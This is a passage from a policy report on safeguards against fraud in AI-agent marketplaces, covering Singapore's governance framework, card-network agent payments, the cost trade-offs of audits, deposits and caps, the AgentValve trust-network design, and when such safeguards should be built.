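In January 2026, Singapore's government launched a framework for AI agents, written by its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and announced in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. In *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, IMDA asks organisations to assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent, and accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent at scale. The law firm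 Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May update added best practices and case studies, including some on multi-agent systems and third-party agents.

The Singaporean framework and the CMA's guidance are both written for organisations that use agents. An open registry with no owner has nobody to follow this advice, so the advice can work only through the companies that trade there.

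Card networks can help identify who is responsible. Mastercard's Agent Pay reached Australia in January 2026, and some customers of two banks there can now authorise an agent to make purchases. Reid and colleagues report that the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer can each see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services over the same period. The card issuer already knows its customer, so an agent that pays this way can be traced to a person. But this identifies the buyer, and most of the frauds in this report come from sellers. Card fees also rule out one-cent payments.

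A government that wants to make any of these safeguards compulsory should publish an estimate of what compliance would cost and how much honest trade it would prevent. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards vary in cost and difficulty, but they leave each organisation to weigh the cost against its own risks. A regulator that sets one rule for everybody has to make that comparison itself.

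### Matching the safeguard to the risk

Checking only the larger trades can keep overhead down. Suppose 1% of trades are fraudulent, the buyer loses the full price, and a 20-cent check stops 80% of frauds. Ignoring false alarms, the check pays for itself on trades above $25. In a market with 990 trades of $1 and ten of $1,000, checking every trade costs $200 and saves buyers $88 on average, while checking only the ten large trades costs $2 and saves them $80.

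Sellers can avoid a price threshold by splitting a $1,000 job into fifty $20 jobs, so the platform should apply the threshold to each seller's total recent sales. Even a one-cent skill needs a careful check if it can access saved passwords.

Platforms could also run a cheap scan on every skill and fully audit only the ones it flags. Suppose ten of 1,000 skills are malicious. A one-cent scan flags nine of them along with 50 honest skills, and a $5 audit of each flagged skill correctly identifies the malicious ones. The total cost is $305, or about $34 for each malicious skill found. Auditing all 1,000 skills would cost $5,000 and find only one more. Attackers could learn to pass the scan, so the platform should also audit a few unflagged skills at random.

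A platform can scale a seller's deposit to the total value of its unfinished jobs. A seller with fifty unfinished $20 jobs could cheat on all of them at once and take $1,000. If the platform can prove half of all frauds, the deposit has to be more than $2,000 to deter this. At 10% interest a year, locking up $2,000 costs about $4 for a week but $100 for six months, so scaled deposits suit work that buyers can judge quickly.

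Finally, a platform can cap what an untrusted agent may receive or owe. Baxi's proposal, described earlier, sets each agent's cap by testing its reliability. The test results expire, because an agent may change after it passes. If an agent scored *R* when last tested, its score after time *t* is

*R* × exp(−*λt*)

where *λ* sets how fast the score falls. Baxi writes that the decline starts slowly and then accelerates, but this formula does the opposite. An agent that only just passes would drop below the pass mark almost immediately and need another audit. A certificate that stayed fully valid for three months and then expired would be simpler and probably cheaper.

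Baxi adds random audits that become more likely the longer an agent goes without one. The daily chance of an audit is 1 − exp(−*μt*), where *t* is the number of days since the last one. If *μ* is 0.01, the chance is about 1% on the first day and 10% on the tenth, and more than half of agents would be audited again within 12 days. Baxi also limits a chain of agents to the lowest tier among its members, which stops a trusted agent from passing a large job to an untested one.

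Without such tests, a cap on each newcomer's unfinished work is inexpensive to run but easy to evade. If the cap is $100, one cheat with 1,000 accounts can still take $100,000.

### How AgentValve limits losses

*AgentValve* proposes a cap that covers all of a cheat's names together, without testing any of them. It represents the market as a network of agents, in which each link has a dollar limit showing how much one agent trusts another. Suppose a buyer wants to pay a code auditor $5. The two have never dealt with each other, but the buyer has a link to a translation agent, which has a link to the auditor.

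1. The buyer's software looks for a route to the auditor with at least $5 of unused trust on every link. It can also split the payment across several routes.
2. A program on the blockchain checks the route, pays the auditor and reserves $5 of trust on both links. No other payment can use that $5 in the meantime.
3. The buyer rates the work. A good rating releases the $5 on both links and adds $5 to a direct link from the buyer to the auditor. A neutral rating only releases it. A bad rating permanently removes $5 from both links.
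4. If the buyer misses the deadline, anyone can ask the program to close the case as if the rating were neutral.

The auditor gets the money at step 2, so a cheated buyer doesn't get a refund. Buyers are protected instead by the limits on the links between agents. Suppose two links, worth $10 each, lead from honest agents to a group of cheats. The cheats can create thousands of accounts and claim unlimited trust in one another, but every payment from an honest buyer has to cross one of those two links. Honest buyers therefore can't have more than $20 at risk with the whole group at any one time.

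This limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake accounts. Two simpler policies set payment limits from each account's ratings but had no overall cap, so the total at risk inevitably grew in proportion to the number of accounts. The tests confirm that the software works as designed but don't show how much fraud it would prevent in a real market.

New sellers get their first link from a "TrustRoot", an account the system assumes is honest. A seller pays a non-refundable fee and receives the same amount of trust, so a $10 fee supports $10 of sales at a time. A cheat that takes $10 and disappears gains nothing. An honest seller pays the same fee but can reuse the link after each successful sale. Somebody has to choose the TrustRoots, so the system still depends on a few judgements about character.

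AgentValve also depends on buyers' judgements of the work. Suppose ten buyers each pay a seller $100 for a good audit and rate it well. The seller now has ten direct links worth $100 each and can take $1,000 by selling those buyers worthless audits. AgentValve limits the size of this fraud but doesn't make it unprofitable, so a platform may still need deposits.

Faults that appear late are a more serious weakness, because the limit applies at any one moment, not to total losses over time. Suppose buyers have a month to rate an audit, but a hidden flaw takes six months to appear. A seller with a $1,000 limit could sell $1,000 of worthless audits every month and take $6,000 before anyone complained. *AgentValve* acknowledges the problem and suggests that deadlines may have to vary by service. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to find faults but also tie up trust that honest sellers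 need.

The system could also block a lot of honest trade while a market is new. The researchers built a network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions made between January and August 2026, then tried 100 random payments. Even with the most generous limits on routes, AgentValve approved only half. The network didn't contain enough trust to carry 44 of the payments by any route. Random payments are a harsh test, because 87% of the real transfers in the data followed an earlier one between the same two owners, and repeat customers can use direct links. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six links each, AgentValve approved nearly every payment when it could split them across at least two routes.

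Dealing with strangers also costs more. The 4 to 21 cent charge mentioned earlier is for a direct link, and a payment over a chain of eight links costs about 11 to 56 cents. A rating adds a few cents.

Malicious buyers can attack the system too. An attacker can pay honest sellers to gain some trust, then send payments through other honest agents and leave false bad ratings, which destroy trust along the whole route. If routes are limited to ten links, each dollar paid to honest sellers can destroy at most $9 of trust between honest agents. A lower limit would reduce the damage but block more honest payments. An attack could cost less than the attacker's payments to sellers, because a seller might refund the attacker.

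### Who should run each safeguard?

Reid and colleagues divide safeguards for markets with shared rules into three layers: what each organisation does with its own agents, what the participants agree to, and what the shared infrastructure enforces. To deal with dishonest bargaining, for example, an organisation can require a person to approve any large or irreversible deal. The participants can agree on standards of conduct, name an arbitrator and allow time to cancel a deal. The infrastructure can record each agent's conduct and enforce the agent's promises.

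Safeguards should generally be run by whoever can do so most cheaply and has a reason to. A company has good reason to limit its own agents' spending, and it knows what they are for. For markets with no central authority, Reid and colleagues recommend that each company also decide which strangers its agents may deal with, how large the deals may be, what checks must come first, and when to withdraw. But no company acting alone can stop one trader from posing as a thousand, so identity has to be part of the shared infrastructure.

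Somebody has to pay for that infrastructure. Reid and colleagues compare agent identity with the certificates that secure websites, which became nearly universal after the organisation Let's Encrypt began issuing them automatically and for free. No such issuer exists for agents, and Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body may be the best candidate. Public funding would also reduce the risk that a dominant platform uses identity to lock out its rivals.

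Automatic "circuit breakers", which slow or pause activity when it passes a limit, also belong in the infrastructure. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the limits secret where agents draw on a shared resource, so that agents can't operate just below them. This would deal with the cheats in earlier examples who stay just inside a published rule. But honest traders couldn't tell what might get them stopped, so a platform should keep pauses short and explain them afterwards.

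### Build safeguards early or wait?

The strongest case for building safeguards early is that some are much harder to add later. Reid and colleagues argue that shared infrastructure, circuit breakers and monitoring are cheaper to set up while markets are forming, and may be impossible to add once many agents depend on the existing arrangements. In the ERC-8004 registries, for example, almost none of the existing ratings came with proof of payment, so a rule requiring proof would now mean discarding nearly all of them or treating them differently from new ones.

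Threats may also grow faster than institutions can respond. Suppose fraud losses double every four months and a safeguard takes a year to build, so losses grow eightfold before it is ready. If the safeguard breaks even at losses of $100,000 a month, the platform has to start building it when losses are $12,500 a month to have it ready by then. Nobody has measured how fast fraud in agent markets is growing, but the markets are changing quickly. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute on the servers that supply tools to agents. The share of these servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

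One argument for waiting is that these markets are small. At the low end of the estimates given earlier, genuine x402 trade couldn't support many safeguards with high fixed costs. Early rules may also target the wrong frauds, because agents' behaviour changes with each new model. Singapore revised its framework after only four months. Voluntary guidance is easy to revise, but a binding rule or a widely used technical standard is much harder to change. Compliance costs would also fall most heavily on small newcomers, leaving the market to a few large firms.

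Whether a platform should build a safeguard now or wait depends on how much more it would cost later. Suppose it costs $1 million to build now and $3 million in a year, and there is a 20% chance that the threat will become serious enough to need it. The expected cost of waiting is 20% of $3 million, or $600,000, plus 20% of whatever harm a serious threat does before the safeguard is built. Waiting is cheaper if that harm would be less than $2 million. If building later would cost $5 million or more, waiting can't be cheaper, because its expected cost is at least $1 million before counting any harm.

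This calculation favours introducing some safeguards earlier than others. Identity systems, records that investigators can use and the ability to pause a market are hard to add later, so they are worth building early, provided no single company controls them. Audits and deposits impose a cost on every seller for as long as they last, and a platform can usually introduce them in weeks, so it can wait until losses approach the break-even level. It can announce that level in advance so that traders know what to expect. But the platform has to measure its losses to do this, so regulators should start by requiring large marketplaces to report fraud, refunds and disputes.
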